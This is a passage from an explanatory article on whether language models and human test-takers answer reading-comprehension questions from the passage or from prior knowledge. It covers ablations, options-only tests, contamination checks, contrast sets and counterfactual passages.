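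It could also explain much of the difference in the ablation. Suppose the background helped RoBERTa-large only with noun phrases. An 11-point gain on the development set would then mean a gain of about 13 points on noun phrases, which would raise the test score by about 6 points. That is more than the observed 1.8 but within the margin of error. Nobody has published the scores without backgrounds by answer type, so this remains a guess.

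Other improvements also shrink on the test set. *Multi-Step Inference for Reasoning Over Paragraphs* introduces a method that separately connects the question to the background and then to the situation. Its best single version raised exact match by 11.7 points on the development set but only 2.0 on the test set. The development gain was still 7.2 points when the researchers chose the model using other data, so tuning to the development questions doesn't fully explain the difference. The researchers recommend treating the official test set as a test on unfamiliar kinds of questions. Ren and colleagues went further and built five new splits from the training and development data, with each background appearing in only one part of a split.

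Some answer keys may also be wrong. In one item, the background explains that the price of a limited edition rises as it sells out, and the situation mentions two remaining copies of the *Mona Lisa* and 120 of *The Kiss*. The model answered that the price of the *Mona Lisa* had most likely risen, which follows from the rule as quoted. But the answer key gives *The Kiss*, and *Multi-Step Inference for Reasoning Over Paragraphs* lists the model's answer as an error.

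The evidence from 2019 and 2020 suggests that RoBERTa-large used the background paragraph on questions like those it had trained on, and that the test set was too noisy and too different from the training set to show how much it did so on other questions. There is little sign that the model relied on stored knowledge instead of the paragraph. This conclusion applies only to RoBERTa, and a model from 2026 is much more likely to know already that bright petals attract insects.

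### Results from 2026

The most recent results come from research on a different problem. To answer many questions about one document, a model normally has to process the document every time or keep a large record of it in memory. Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Encode Once, Answer Many*, trained a second network to convert a text into an adapter, a small set of extra weights for the model. With the adapter, the model can answer when given only the question, and the tester can reuse the adapter for every question about that text.

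To judge the method, Zhong and colleagues needed the ordinary model's scores with and without the text on six benchmarks, including ROPES. The model was Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba. They tested it with and without an instruction to output only the answer.

| What the model received | F1 with the instruction (%) | F1 without it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Question and passage | 57.1 | 2.4 |
| Question, with the passage as an adapter | 49.4 | 4.2 |
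| Question alone | 35.6 | 1.8 |

The paper therefore reports a plain no-passage score for ROPES, and the passage gain is 21.5 points. Unlike in the 2019 experiment, the model received only the question. The situation was apparently missing along with the background, so we can't tell from the gain which part of the passage helped.

Zhong and colleagues describe the model as already competitive on ROPES without the text and attribute this to its prior knowledge. An F1 of 35.6% is weak evidence for that. A model can't work out from biology alone which of John's categories relies on animals, and guessing between "more" and "less" would score 50%. Some questions can be answered without the text, such as whether a freezer adds energy to water or removes it, or whether Mathew's strength will increase or decrease after three months away from the gym. The score probably comes from a mix of questions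 like these, lucky guesses and partial credit.

The instruction about format affected the scores more than the passage did. Without the instruction, the model wrote long answers that contained, on average, 98.9% of the words in the answer key (recall), but so many other words that F1 fell to 2.4%. With the instruction, recall was 90.1%, but precision was still only 52.7%. A reply that discusses both category A and category B contains the key's words whichever category is correct, so high recall doesn't mean the answers were right.

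*Doc-to-LoRA* (2026), which introduced an earlier method of the same kind, provides another sign that wordiness lowered the score. With the passage, a Google model with about two billion weights scored 74.6% on ROPES by ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap similar to F1. The Qwen model, with twice as many weights, scored 57.1% on the same measure. *Doc-to-LoRA* also tested that Qwen model and found its answers wordy even when the prompt asked for only the answer. The paper charts the Google model's score without the passage but doesn't give the number.

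Benchmark scores could not separate reading from memory, so Zhong and colleagues built additional tests. Some of their passages contradicted well-known facts, for example by moving a famous landmark. With the passage in its prompt, the Qwen model followed the text 84.7% of the time and gave the familiar fact 11.9% of the time. On passages about invented people and places, it got 91.4% of the questions right with the text and 1.3% without it. This small model can take a single stated fact from a passage, but ROPES requires it to apply a rule to a new case.

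Interpreting further ROPES scores requires knowing what each prompt contained. *PromptSource*, a collection of more than 2,000 prompt templates for about 170 datasets, lets researchers turn the same dataset into many different tasks. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for P3*, which describes the public pool of prompts built with PromptSource, lists a version of ROPES called "ropes_background_new_situation_answer", a name that indicates the prompt includes both the background and the situation. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021), whose models were trained on part of this pool, labels some templates as not for the original task, including one that gives the model a summary and asks for the news article. A ROPES template that left out the background would in effect repeat the 2019 ablation, and averaging its score with those of complete templates would hide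 the difference.

No published result appears to show how a leading model of 2026 does on ROPES when only the background is missing.

### An experiment that would settle the matter

The missing experiment would be inexpensive. A tester would give several current models the same ROPES questions alone, with the situation, and with both the situation and the background. Each prompt would list two possible answers in random order and require the model to choose one. This would remove the problems with wordy answers and partial credit, and make the chance level 50% in every condition. Where workers wrote questions in pairs, the answer to one can serve as the wrong option for the other.

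The explanations predict different scores:

| How the model answers | Question alone | With the situation | With situation and background |
|---|---|---|---|
| It already knows the rules | About 50% | High | Equally high |
| It takes the rules from the background | About 50% | About 50% | High |
| It can't apply a rule to a situation | About 50% | About 50% | About 50% |
| It relies on clues in the question or remembers the answers | Above 50% | Equally far above 50% | Equally far above 50% |

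A real model would probably show a mixture, and the increase in score at each step would measure how much each part of the passage contributed. Questions like the one about the freezer would raise the score even when the model sees only the question, so the tester should identify them and report them separately.

Prompted models need no training set, so the tester could use the 12,612 training and development questions as well as the official test. Nine people wrote these questions about some 1,600 situations, so the result would depend much less on the habits of two writers. Under the same assumptions as before, the margin for the difference between two conditions would shrink from ±4.7 points to about ±2. The answers have been public for years, and models may have memorized some of them, but memorization would also raise their scores when they received the question alone.

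The tester should also have people answer a few hundred of the questions without the background paragraphs. If they did nearly as well as the 82.7% that Lin and colleagues measured for people who had the paragraphs, most of the rules would be common knowledge, and the paragraphs would add little for human readers either.

Even this design wouldn't show whether a model reads a background paragraph it doesn't need, just as a correct duty rate doesn't show whether a model used the customs notice. To find out, the tester would have to replace the paragraph about pollinators with one that states a different rule.

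## Finding out why a question can be answered without the passage

RoBERTa did slightly better than guessing on ROPES without the background paragraph. This could be because of science it had already learned or because of the questions it had trained on. Any high score without the passage has the same two possible explanations, and designers need to find out which applies before they change the benchmark. Better wrong options won't help much if the model has already learned the answer, and memorised questions have to be replaced with new ones.

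### Four causes and their tests

One question in RACE++, which adds college exams to RACE's school exams, asks whom the charity Make-A-Wish helps. The options are sick children, serious officers, famous actors and popular singers. A model that answers correctly without the passage may be using information about Make-A-Wish from its training data, or it may be ruling out famous actors and popular singers because they rarely need a charity's help.

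Two edits to the question would show whether a model is using background knowledge about Make-A-Wish or ruling out silly options. The first replaces the wrong options with "homeless families", "stray dogs" and "wounded soldiers". A model using background knowledge should still answer correctly, while one that was ruling out silly options should do much worse. The second keeps the original options but gives the charity an invented name. Knowledge of Make-A-Wish then no longer helps, so a model that still picks "sick children" is relying on the options.

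Even without knowing about charities, the model may answer correctly because it has learned a pattern in how the benchmark's writers word correct answers (an annotation artifact) or because it saw this question and its answer during training (contamination).

| Cause | Test | Result that points to this cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background knowledge | Remove the options, reword the question and ask for a free response | The model still answers correctly | Ask about something that only the passage establishes |
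| Implausible wrong options | Keep the question and the correct answer, but write plausible wrong options | Accuracy falls towards chance | Replace the wrong options |
| Annotation artifacts | Show only the options to a model trained on this benchmark and to one trained on another | Only the first model beats chance | Change how people write the questions, or rebalance the answers |
| Contamination | Compare published questions with new ones of the same kind, and check whether the model recites test items | Accuracy is lower on the new questions, or the model recites old ones | Write new questions and keep them private |

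Each test can mislead. Recalling an answer is harder than recognising it, so a model that fails without the options may still know enough to pick the right one from a list. A question can also be answerable without the passage for several reasons at once. The Make-A-Wish question is about a famous charity, has weak wrong options, and has been public for years. The tests therefore work best on a whole set of questions, where they can show how much of the score each cause might explain.

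### Showing only the options

In *World Knowledge in Multiple Choice Reading Comprehension*, Liusie, Raina and Gales (2022) trained ELECTRA, a language model from BERT's generation, on RACE++, Cosmos QA and ReClor, three benchmarks with four options per question. ReClor tests graduate-level logical reasoning. They trained a separate model for each combination of inputs (passage, question and options).

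| Benchmark | Passage, question and options (%) | Question and options (%) | Options only (%) | Passage and options (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE++ | 85.0 | 57.3 | 41.8 | 68.2 |
| Cosmos QA | 84.5 | 68.5 | 57.4 | 79.0 |
| ReClor | 69.8 | 51.8 | 49.0 | 68.4 |

Random guessing would score 25% on each of these benchmarks. With the question and options but no passage, the model beat chance on ReClor by 26.8 points. With only the options, it still beat chance by 24.0 points, which is 90% of that lead. The model kept 74% of its lead on Cosmos QA and 52% on RACE++ when the question was removed. This suggests that it hardly used the question on ReClor, while about half of its lead on RACE++ depended on connecting the question to the options.

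The last column shows a weakness that a no-passage test would miss. With the passage but no question, the model scored only 1.4 points lower on ReClor and 5.5 points lower on Cosmos QA. It could usually find the correct option without knowing the question.

A high options-only score can come from artifacts in the benchmark or from the model's background knowledge. Correct options might be longer or more cautious than the others, which would be an artifact. But if one option states a fact and the other three state falsehoods, a model can use its knowledge to choose the true one. To distinguish these causes, a tester can try a model that has learned one benchmark's patterns on another benchmark.

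### Moving a model to another benchmark

When Liusie and colleagues trained a model on the options of RACE++ alone and tested it on Cosmos QA, it scored 21.4%, slightly below chance. Whatever it had learned about the wording of correct answers in English exams from China didn't help with questions about American-style blog posts. A model trained on RACE++ questions and options, still without passages, scored 54.0% on Cosmos QA. Patterns in the options can't explain that score, so the model must have been matching options to questions, either by identifying the likely answer or by rejecting unlikely ones.

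The no-passage model trained on Cosmos QA scored 68.5%, 14.5 points higher than the one trained on RACE++. Models that had the passage differed by almost exactly as much, scoring 84.5% after training on Cosmos QA and 70.1% after training on RACE++. Part or all of the no-passage difference may therefore come from practice with Cosmos QA's kind of text and question, rather than from artifacts in the dataset.

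On ReClor, by contrast, the RACE++ model scored 34.0% with only the options and 34.8% with the question as well, far below the 51.8% of a no-passage model trained on ReClor. An options-only model trained on ReClor scored 26.1% on RACE++ and 18.3% on Cosmos QA. What it had learned worked on ReClor but not on the other two, as one would expect from an annotation artifact. ReClor's training set has only 4,638 questions, so a model trained on it may simply have learned less that would transfer. Even so, artifacts are the most likely main cause of ReClor's high no-passage score and an unlikely main cause of Cosmos QA's.

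In *Analyzing Multiple-Choice Reading and Listening Comprehension Tests*, Raina, Liusie and Gales (2023) took a no-passage model trained on RACE++ and tested it on two more datasets. On DREAM, which asks three-option questions about dialogues from English exams, it scored 46.1%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. On IBM-Debater, which asks whether a speech supports or opposes a proposal, it scored exactly 50%.

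IBM-Debater has equal numbers of speeches for and against each topic, so a model that sees only the topic is right half the time, no matter what it knows. Such a dataset is a useful control, because a score above 50% would mean the tester had accidentally left some information about the speeches in the prompt.

### Counting the options that remain

Liusie and colleagues measure how uncertain the model is about each question, because accuracy over a whole benchmark can't identify the questions that need repair. Overall accuracy also can't distinguish a model that knows some of the answers from one that only rules out options, the same problem that limits the correction for guessing.

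Their measure starts with the probability *p* that the model gives each option. Entropy, written H, expresses the uncertainty in bits:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

effective number of options = 2^H

If a model gives each of four options a probability of 0.25, entropy is 2 bits and the effective number of options is 4. If it gives one option a probability of 1, entropy is 0 and the effective number is 1. A model that always rules out two options and splits its probability equally between the other two would have an entropy of 1 bit and an effective number of 2 on every question. A model that gives the correct answer a probability of 1 on a third of the questions and guesses evenly on the rest would have an effective number of 1 on that third and 4 on the others.

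Suppose that, without the passage, a model gives the options probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1:

H = −(0.7 × log₂ 0.7 + 3 × 0.1 × log₂ 0.1) = 1.36 bits

effective number of options = 2^1.36 ≈ 2.56

Without the passage, the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing blindly among two and a half options instead of four. With the passage, the probabilities become 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, and entropy falls from 1.36 to 0.24 bits, a reduction of 1.12 bits. This reduction is the second measure, which the researchers call an approximation of the mutual information between the passage and the answer.

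Both measures depend on the model's probabilities matching its accuracy. On average, ELECTRA gave its chosen answer a probability about 5 percentage points higher than its accuracy. Liusie and colleagues corrected this by dividing the model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities, choosing the constant so that this average equalled the accuracy. The correction doesn't change which answers the model chooses. A tester who can't see a current model's probabilities could estimate them by asking the same question many times with the options in random order and counting how often the model picks each one.

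On RACE++, the no-passage model had an effective number of options close to 1 for a significant number of questions. For others the number was between 2 and 3, and the model had apparently ruled out some of the options. One of the paper's examples gives "David" as an option for the name of Mina's sister, which anyone can reject without the passage. The model was right more often when it had fewer options left, so its confidence reflected how answerable the questions were without the passage.

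### Checking the measures against people

Three graduate students then answered the questions that scored highest and lowest on each measure. For the first measure, they worked without the passages. For the second, they answered each question without the passage and then again with it.

| Questions | Result | Students | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with the lowest no-passage entropy | Accuracy without the passage | 91.7% | 99.0% |
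| 100 with the highest no-passage entropy | Accuracy without the passage | 31.7% | 24.3% |
| 50 with the largest entropy reduction | Gain from the passage | 69.3 points | 68.0 points |
| 50 with the smallest entropy reduction | Gain from the passage | 24.7 points | 3.3 points |

The students had not trained on thousands of exam questions, so they had little chance to learn the writers' habits. Their score of 91.7% suggests that knowledge and weak wrong options explain why most of the questions on which the model was most confident can be answered without the passage. Some of these questions tested vocabulary, such as the meaning of "scorched", which is a flaw only if the exam is not meant to test vocabulary. The students were well educated, and younger candidates might have known less. Liusie and colleagues did not test people on the questions in the middle of the scale.

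Entropy reduction worked less well for questions where it was low. On questions where the passage added 3.3 points to the model's accuracy, it added 24.7 points to the students'. The students may have lacked some knowledge or missed clues that the model could use. But the measure is also limited, because entropy reflects only how sure a model is, not which answer it is sure of.

In the example of Marta's loaves, a model might give "they turned into bread" a probability of 0.97 without the story, and "they burned" a probability of 0.97 with it. Entropy is 0.24 bits both times, so the reduction is zero even though the passage changed the answer. A designer who deleted every question with a small entropy reduction would delete this one, even though it tests reading better than most.

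Liusie and colleagues found a small fraction of questions on which the passage raised the model's entropy, meaning that the model was less certain with the passage than without it. The no-passage model often answered these questions wrongly, and the researchers suggest that the passages conflicted with ordinary knowledge. They attribute the negative estimates of mutual information to the model's imperfection, since mutual information can't be negative. However, this is only true of the average over many passages, and even a perfect reader can become less certain after reading a particular one.

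Recording the probability of the correct answer solves the problem. In the example of the loaves, that probability would rise from perhaps 0.01 to 0.97, a gain of log₂(0.97 / 0.01) = 6.6 bits. A low effective number without the passage should count against a question only if the option the model rates most probable is also the correct one.

### Human exams without the passages

Education researchers had tested people without the passages decades earlier. Tuinman (1973–74) checked five major reading tests this way. The most heated dispute came later, over the SAT, the American college admissions test. Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues (1990) reported in *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without Passages on the SAT* that college students scored well above chance on its reading questions without the passages. Students who did well without them tended to have high verbal SAT scores. The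 researchers concluded that the reading task substantially measured factors unrelated to reading comprehension.

In *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*, Powers and Wilson (1993) gave students questions like those planned for the College Board's revised SAT, but without the passages, and asked how they had answered them. According to Education Week (1994), the 350 high school juniors scored above chance but below 10,000 others who had taken the test with its passages. The strategies the juniors mentioned most often, which were also the most likely to work, were choosing answers consistent with the other questions and reconstructing the passage's theme from the whole set of questions.

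Freedle and Kostin (1996), in *Construct Validity of the Scholastic Assessment Test*, used this kind of evidence to defend the exam. They found that people who had not seen a passage guessed better when it came with more questions, because they could combine information from those questions. They argued that looking for a coherent theme is also part of ordinary reading, so the link between scores with and without passages did not make the test invalid. In an earlier analysis, which *The SAT Reading Task in Question* disputes, they had used 46 passage features and 19 question features to predict difficulty. The passage features sometimes explained more than half of the variation, while the question features explained little.

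Freedle and Kostin have a good explanation of how students managed without the passages, but it doesn't remove the problem. A student who works out a theme from five questions has shown verbal skill, perhaps even reading skill, but not comprehension of the passage. *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without the Passages on the SAT–I* reports that students again scored much better than chance without the passages on the revised test, and it classifies more than 60% of the items as flawed.

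If a tester puts all the questions about Marta in one prompt, a language model can infer what happened to the loaves from the question "Why was the kitchen full of smoke?" Asking each question in a separate conversation prevents this, and comparing the model's scores under the two arrangements would show how much the questions reveal about one another.

Psychologists use the Gray Oral Reading Test to identify children with reading disorders. In 2006, Keenan and Betjemann found that children who hadn't seen the passages answered 56 of the 65 questions in its third edition correctly at rates above chance, and about 16 of them more than 75% of the time. Children with reading disorders did worse than other children only on the questions that needed the passage. A child who couldn't read the stories well could therefore earn marks on the other questions and appear to have no difficulty.

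PAR, which sells the fifth edition, says that its comprehension questions have been completely revised and that their open-ended format "ensures that the items are passage-dependent". Removing the options prevents children from ruling out bad ones, but they can still use what they already know, as the question about Tallinn shows.

A no-passage score can also overstate how many questions students can answer without reading, because it includes lucky guesses. Coleman and colleagues found that college students got 44% to 47% of questions right on the Nelson–Denny Reading Test for adults without the passages, where chance was 20%. After correction for guessing, the students could answer about a third of the questions. Lee, Godwin and Drieghe point out that the uncorrected scores still leave the test measuring more than general knowledge. Students did better on science questions (47% to 57%)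 than on humanities questions (31% to 37%). The passages came from school and college textbooks, so some students had probably studied the science before.

An average score can also hide individual questions that most students can answer without the passage. Cheng and Gao (2002), in *Passage Dependence in Standardized Reading Comprehension*, gave two groups of Chinese university students the College English Test without its passages. The groups averaged only 39.9% and 28.9%, but on some questions, about nine in ten students answered correctly.

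Testing people is slow, so *Increasing the Routine Feasibility of Passage Independence Checks for Multiple Choice Tests* proposes using language models for the first check. It tests this on 79 questions about 12 passages from PIRLS, an international reading study for primary schools. A model that had seen the published questions during training would wrongly flag some that children couldn't answer without the passage, so people should still check the ones it flags.

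### Exams with a record of every wrong choice

Exam boards have records of how many people chose each option, which most benchmark creators lack. In *Analysis of the Cambridge Multiple-Choice Questions Reading Dataset*, Liusie, Raina and colleagues (2023) studied 448 questions from Cambridge's English exams, ranging from B1 (intermediate) to C2 (the most advanced), each answered by at least 100 candidates. They tested ELECTRA models trained on RACE++ with and without the passages.

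| Level | Questions | With passage (%) | Without passage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 115 | 90.4 | 50.4 |
| B2 | 222 | 73.4 | 48.6 |
| C1 | 72 | 56.9 | 51.4 |
| C2 | 39 | 64.1 | 48.7 |

Even on professionally tested questions, the model scored about twice the chance level without reading the passage. Adding the passage raised its score by 40 points at B1 but only 5.5 at C1. The model had trouble using the advanced passages, even though they contained what a good reader needed. At every level, the candidates' most popular answer was correct on about 90% of questions, so the smaller gain can't be explained mainly by advanced questions that hardly need their passages. The C2 figures come from only 39 questions, so each could easily be off by 15 points.

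The researchers define a poor wrong option as one that fewer than 10% of candidates choose. This is an easy way to find options to review, but the candidates had read the passage. An option that attracts people who haven't read the passage may be easy to reject after reading it, and such an option works as intended. To find options that people can reject without reading, the exam board would need the same counts from candidates who had no passage.

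### Catching a model reciting the test

Knowledge and weak options can explain why a model correctly answers a question about a charity, but not why it would write out the next 15 questions of a test it had never been shown. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, from November 2026, looks for this behaviour in four base models, which are language models not yet trained to follow instructions.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gives each model a few solved examples and one test question, then lets it keep writing after its answer. A program compares the output with the rest of the test. An item counts as leaked only if the model reproduces the complete question and the correct answer, along with either all the options or the passage. The comparison ignores capitalization and spacing, but a paraphrase doesn't count.

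Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 85.4% of the 500 test questions in OpenBookQA, the science questions mentioned earlier. After one question about saving money for a vacation, it continued through the test in order, and 14 of the next 15 items matched completely. On a programming benchmark, it copied the misspelling "examble". The other three models, from DeepSeek, Tencent and Xiaomi, reproduced no complete OpenBookQA item.

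Proof that a model saw the questions doesn't measure how much they raised its score. The paper recalculates each score with every leaked item marked wrong, which lowers ERNIE's OpenBookQA score from 98.6% to 14.2%. But this assumes that ERNIE could not have answered any of the leaked questions without memorising them. By these figures, ERNIE correctly answered 71 (97%) of the 73 questions it did not recite, though it may have memorised those too. Still, the other models scored 88% to 96% on the full test, so most of the questions are easy for current models, and contamination may have added only a few points to ERNIE's score.

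The results for DROP, the only dedicated reading benchmark of the 20 in the study, are harder to interpret. The models reproduced between 1.9% and 3.3% of its items under the strict rule, and between 7.7% and 12.5% if only the question had to match. The strict figures could be too low, because the models had to stop after 256 tokens (roughly 190 words), which leaves little room to recite a passage. They could also be too high, because DROP has many questions about each passage, and a model could copy the passage from its prompt and happen to write another of the benchmark's stock questions about it.

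A similar problem led the researchers to disregard the matches on WinoGrande, a common-sense test made of paired sentences that differ by one word. A model shown one sentence can easily write the other, and all four models matched 13% to 14% of the test's items. The match rates for DROP are also similar across the four models, including the two that reproduced little else, so they are weak evidence of contamination.

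Finding no matches doesn't rule out contamination, since training on a question may help a model answer it even if the model can't reproduce it. The study also did not include RACE, MC-TACO or ROPES. For those benchmarks, a tester could start with questions about details that nobody could know or easily guess without the passage, such as the fact that Marta was meeting the ferry from Tallinn. If a model gets many of these questions right without the passages, it was probably trained on the stories or the test questions. To find out which, the tester could ask new questions about the same stories. A model should be able to answer those only if it memorised the stories themselves.

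## Changing the passage to see whether the answer follows

Removing a passage shows whether a model can answer without it, but to test whether the model uses the passage when it is there, researchers can alter a detail, as in the example of the changed duty rate, and see whether the answer changes to match.

Researchers alter passages in three main ways. For a contrast set, they make small, realistic edits that usually change the correct answer. They also write counterfactual passages, which contradict the facts or what the model learned in training, and fictional-entity passages, which describe invented people, places or things that the model has no stored facts about. The story of Marta's loaves can illustrate all three.

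| Kind of change | Altered text | Question | Answer that follows the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast set | The ferry was on time, and when Marta got home the kitchen smelled of fresh bread | What happened to the loaves? | They baked properly |
| Counterfactual passage | She met the ferry from Tallinn, the capital of Latvia | Which country has Tallinn as its capital? | Latvia |
| Fictional-entity passage | She met the ferry from Ostrel, the capital of Varnland | Which country has Ostrel as its capital? | Varnland |

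### Editing test items by hand

Gardner and colleagues introduced contrast sets in 2020 and wrote them for ten datasets, including ROPES and MC-TACO. They made one or more slightly edited versions of a test item and grouped them with the original. Their main measure is consistency, the share of groups in which the model gets every item right. If an edit reverses the correct answer but the model gives the same answer both times, it gets one of the two items wrong and gets no credit for that group.

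For ROPES, two researchers wrote 974 edits in about 65 hours, or about four minutes per edit. Some edits reversed the rule in the background paragraph. Others swapped facts in the situation, for example by moving grey tree frogs from the woods to the wetlands, and some added a step of reasoning. For MC-TACO, two researchers wrote 646 edits in about 12 hours. They changed the case but kept the kind of knowledge a question required, for example by changing Tom from a heavy drinker to a man with healthy habits.

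Gardner and colleagues wanted the creators of a dataset to make the edits themselves, because they know best what the dataset is supposed to test. Software can swap words by rule, but it usually can't change the correct answer reliably unless it can already do the task. Gardner and colleagues also kept models out of the process, because keeping only the edits that fool one model would tailor the test to that model's weaknesses and make comparisons with other models unfair.

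The argument against automatic editing is weaker now that language models can do many of these tasks. In *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (2024), a language model generates the contrast sets. But bias is still a concern, since a model that handles a kind of sentence badly may also edit it badly.

Even a perfect score on a contrast set can't confirm that a model has the ability being tested. Nobody can write every variation of a passage, and a model may get the few that exist right without that ability. It could answer the edited item about Tom correctly by associating the word "healthy" with not drinking, without knowing how often people drink. Failure is more informative, because it shows that the model's answers don't follow the text at least sometimes.

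### Low consistency on ROPES and MC-TACO

Gardner and colleagues fine-tuned a version of RoBERTa on each dataset and then tested it. For MC-TACO, they fine-tuned on the small development set. All scores are exact match.

| | ROPES | MC-TACO |
|---|---|---|
| Original test items (%) | 47.7 | 38.0 |
| Edited items (%) | 32.5 | 14.0 |
| Consistency (%) | 17.6 | 8.0 |
| People, original items (%) | 76.0 | – |
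| People, edited items (%) | 73.0 | – |

On ROPES, the model lost 15.2 points on the edited items and people lost only 3.0, so the edits didn't just make the questions harder for everyone. The human readers were the researchers themselves, but none of them answered items they had edited. The model was weak at this task to begin with. Most ROPES questions have two plausible answers, so guessing at random would get both the original and edited versions right 25% of the time, more often than the model did.

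The fall on MC-TACO is harder to interpret because the editors also changed the candidate answers, so that each question had both plausible and implausible ones. In the original test, about 29% of questions had only likely or only unlikely candidates, and a model that leaned towards one label could get those entirely right. Part of the 24-point fall may therefore come from the new candidates rather than the sentence. Gardner and colleagues did not test people on the edited MC-TACO items, which would have helped settle this.

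Consistency also depends heavily on accuracy, since a model that gets few items right can't get many pairs right. One remedy is the more lenient measure described in *Investigating a Benchmark for Training-set free Evaluation of Linguistic Capabilities* (2024), which counts only the pairs whose original item the model answered correctly. If the models were as accurate on the items chosen for editing as on the whole test, they were still right after the edit in about 37% of those pairs on ROPES (17.6 / 47.7) and 21% on MC-TACO (8.0 / 38.0).

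Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, propose another remedy. They ask how consistent a model would be if its correct answers fell at random among the items. For *n* pairs and *a* correct answers, the probability that exactly *c* pairs are entirely right is:

P(c) = C(n, c) × C(n − c, a − 2c) × 2^(a − 2c) / C(2n, a)

C(x, y) is the number of ways to choose *y* things from *x*. The numerator counts the ways to choose the *c* complete pairs, then the pairs with one correct answer, then which item in each of those is correct. Summing the probabilities of every value up to the observed *c* gives the relative consistency, the chance that a random arrangement would have no more complete pairs than the model.

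RoBERTa's relative consistency is 97.8% on ROPES and 95.2% on MC-TACO. But if the same number of correct answers were arranged at random, consistency would be about 16.1% on ROPES and 6.8% on MC-TACO, only 1.5 and 1.2 points lower than RoBERTa's. With hundreds of pairs, even a difference this small produces a high relative consistency. Johnson and Marasović are therefore too generous in taking the 95.2% on MC-TACO as a sign that the model had generalized well in the few cases it got right.

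Later models did better. Johnson and Marasović also analyse a 2021 experiment in which Dua and colleagues tested T5, a text-generating model from Google, on 844 pairs of ROPES questions. T5 answered 65.7% of the questions correctly and got both questions right in 52.1% of the pairs, clearly above the 43% expected if its correct answers were spread randomly across the pairs. Training it to compare the two questions in a pair raised the scores to 76.6% and 64.7%.

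Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, reran the 2020 contrast sets on Flan-T5, a version of T5 with 11 billion weights. Consistency on ROPES and MC-TACO rose a lot but remained low. Asking the model to explain its reasoning did not raise consistency on any dataset, but sampling several explanations and taking the most common answer helped on MC-TACO. Flan-T5 had been trained on data from both benchmarks, so familiarity with the tasks may explain some of the gain. No one appears to have published scores for a leading 2026 model on either contrast set.

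### Passages that contradict the facts

A contrast set usually replaces one believable text with another. A counterfactual passage tests memory more directly, because the text supports one answer and the model's stored knowledge supports another.

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, created such conflicts automatically. Their program picks out questions whose answer is a name, date or number and replaces that answer throughout the passage. In one example, the altered passage says that the United States declared war on Taiwan in April 1917. Asked whom the United States fought in the First World War, the model still answered "Germany".

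They tested only questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passage, then sorted its new answers into the original answer, the substitute, and anything else. From the first two they calculated a memorization ratio:

memorization ratio = original answers / (original answers + substitute answers)

Suppose a model answers questions on 100 altered passages, giving the original answer 10 times, the substitute 40 times and something else 50 times. The ratio is low, at 10 / (10 + 40) = 0.20, even though the model followed the text in only 40 cases. The ratio leaves out the third group, which was large in the experiments, so a tester should report all three shares.

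Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned a T5 model on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Its ratio was 27.1% on new questions whose answers also appeared in the fine-tuning data, and 1.5% on new questions whose answers did not. Most of the answers it repeated therefore seem to have come from fine-tuning rather than from the general text it was trained on earlier. The ratio also rose with model size, from under 15% with 60 million weights to at least 50% with 11 billion on questions with familiar answers.

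How a model is trained to use documents also strongly affects whether its answers follow the passage. When Longpre and colleagues added altered passages to the training data, the memorization ratio on questions with familiar answers fell from 27.1% to 1.9%. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) found that a model trained to read several passages at once seldom repeated memorized answers, with a ratio below 3.6% on Natural Questions and below 8.5% on a trivia benchmark.

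A low ratio doesn't always mean that a model follows the text over its memory. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out that the model may never have learned the original answer, so it had no memory for the altered text to contradict. It could have answered correctly from the original passage just by reading. A tester can check for this by first asking each question without a passage and keeping only those the model answers correctly.

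Automatic replacement also damages some passages. People marked the expected answer 82% of the time in a sample of altered passages and 91% of the time in the originals. A model that gives a different answer may therefore be reading a passage that also confuses people.

### Belief bias

*Locke's Holiday* (Søgaard, 2021) went further and used statements that nobody would believe. One passage says, "Washington is a number. Boston is a city." When asked what Washington is, the models answered "a city". Søgaard compares this to belief bias in people, the tendency to judge a statement by whether it fits their beliefs instead of by its logic.

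Søgaard wrote 20 such passages and had three people answer each question. All 60 answers were right. A program then used the passages as templates, substituting other words to produce 11,699 items.

| Model | SQuAD 2.0, exact match (%) | Unbelievable passages, exact match (%) | Unbelievable passages, F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 59.2 | 15.9 | 27.6 |
| ELMo-BiDAF | 59.3 | 30.4 | 34.6 |
| TransformerQA | 86.5 | 26.7 | 39.0 |
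| NAQANet | 80.9 | 9.6 | 17.4 |

The models did far worse on these passages than on SQuAD 2.0, even though the passages are only a sentence or two long and always contain the answer. The older ELMo-BiDAF had the best exact-match score, so Søgaard suggests that more advanced models may be more prone to belief bias. By F1, however, the newer TransformerQA did better.

It is also unclear how much of the failure is due to belief. The generated items include "Ranch is a lobe. Vineyard is an inn," which is strange as well as false. People answered only the 20 handwritten questions, not these. The wrong answers were often related to the word in the question, as "Boston" is to "Washington". When Søgaard used unrelated words in the simplest template, NAQANet's exact match rose from 15% to 21%, so related words explain a small part of the problem. A set of true statements in the same form, such as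 "Washington is a city. Seven is a number," would show how much the odd style matters.

### Strong readers with low counterfactual scores

Counterfactual passages were still a problem for the much larger models of early 2025. MRCEval, the benchmark with separate scores for comprehension and outside knowledge, includes 200 of them. Ma and colleagues found that the counterfactual part had the largest share of the questions that six strong models all got wrong. The next table compares scores on that part with scores on ordinary SQuAD questions in the same benchmark.

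| Model | SQuAD questions (%) | Counterfactual passages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 57.5 | 52.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.1 | 47.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.3 | 21.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6 | 16.0 |
| GPT-4o | 90.9 | 12.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90.9 | 9.0 |

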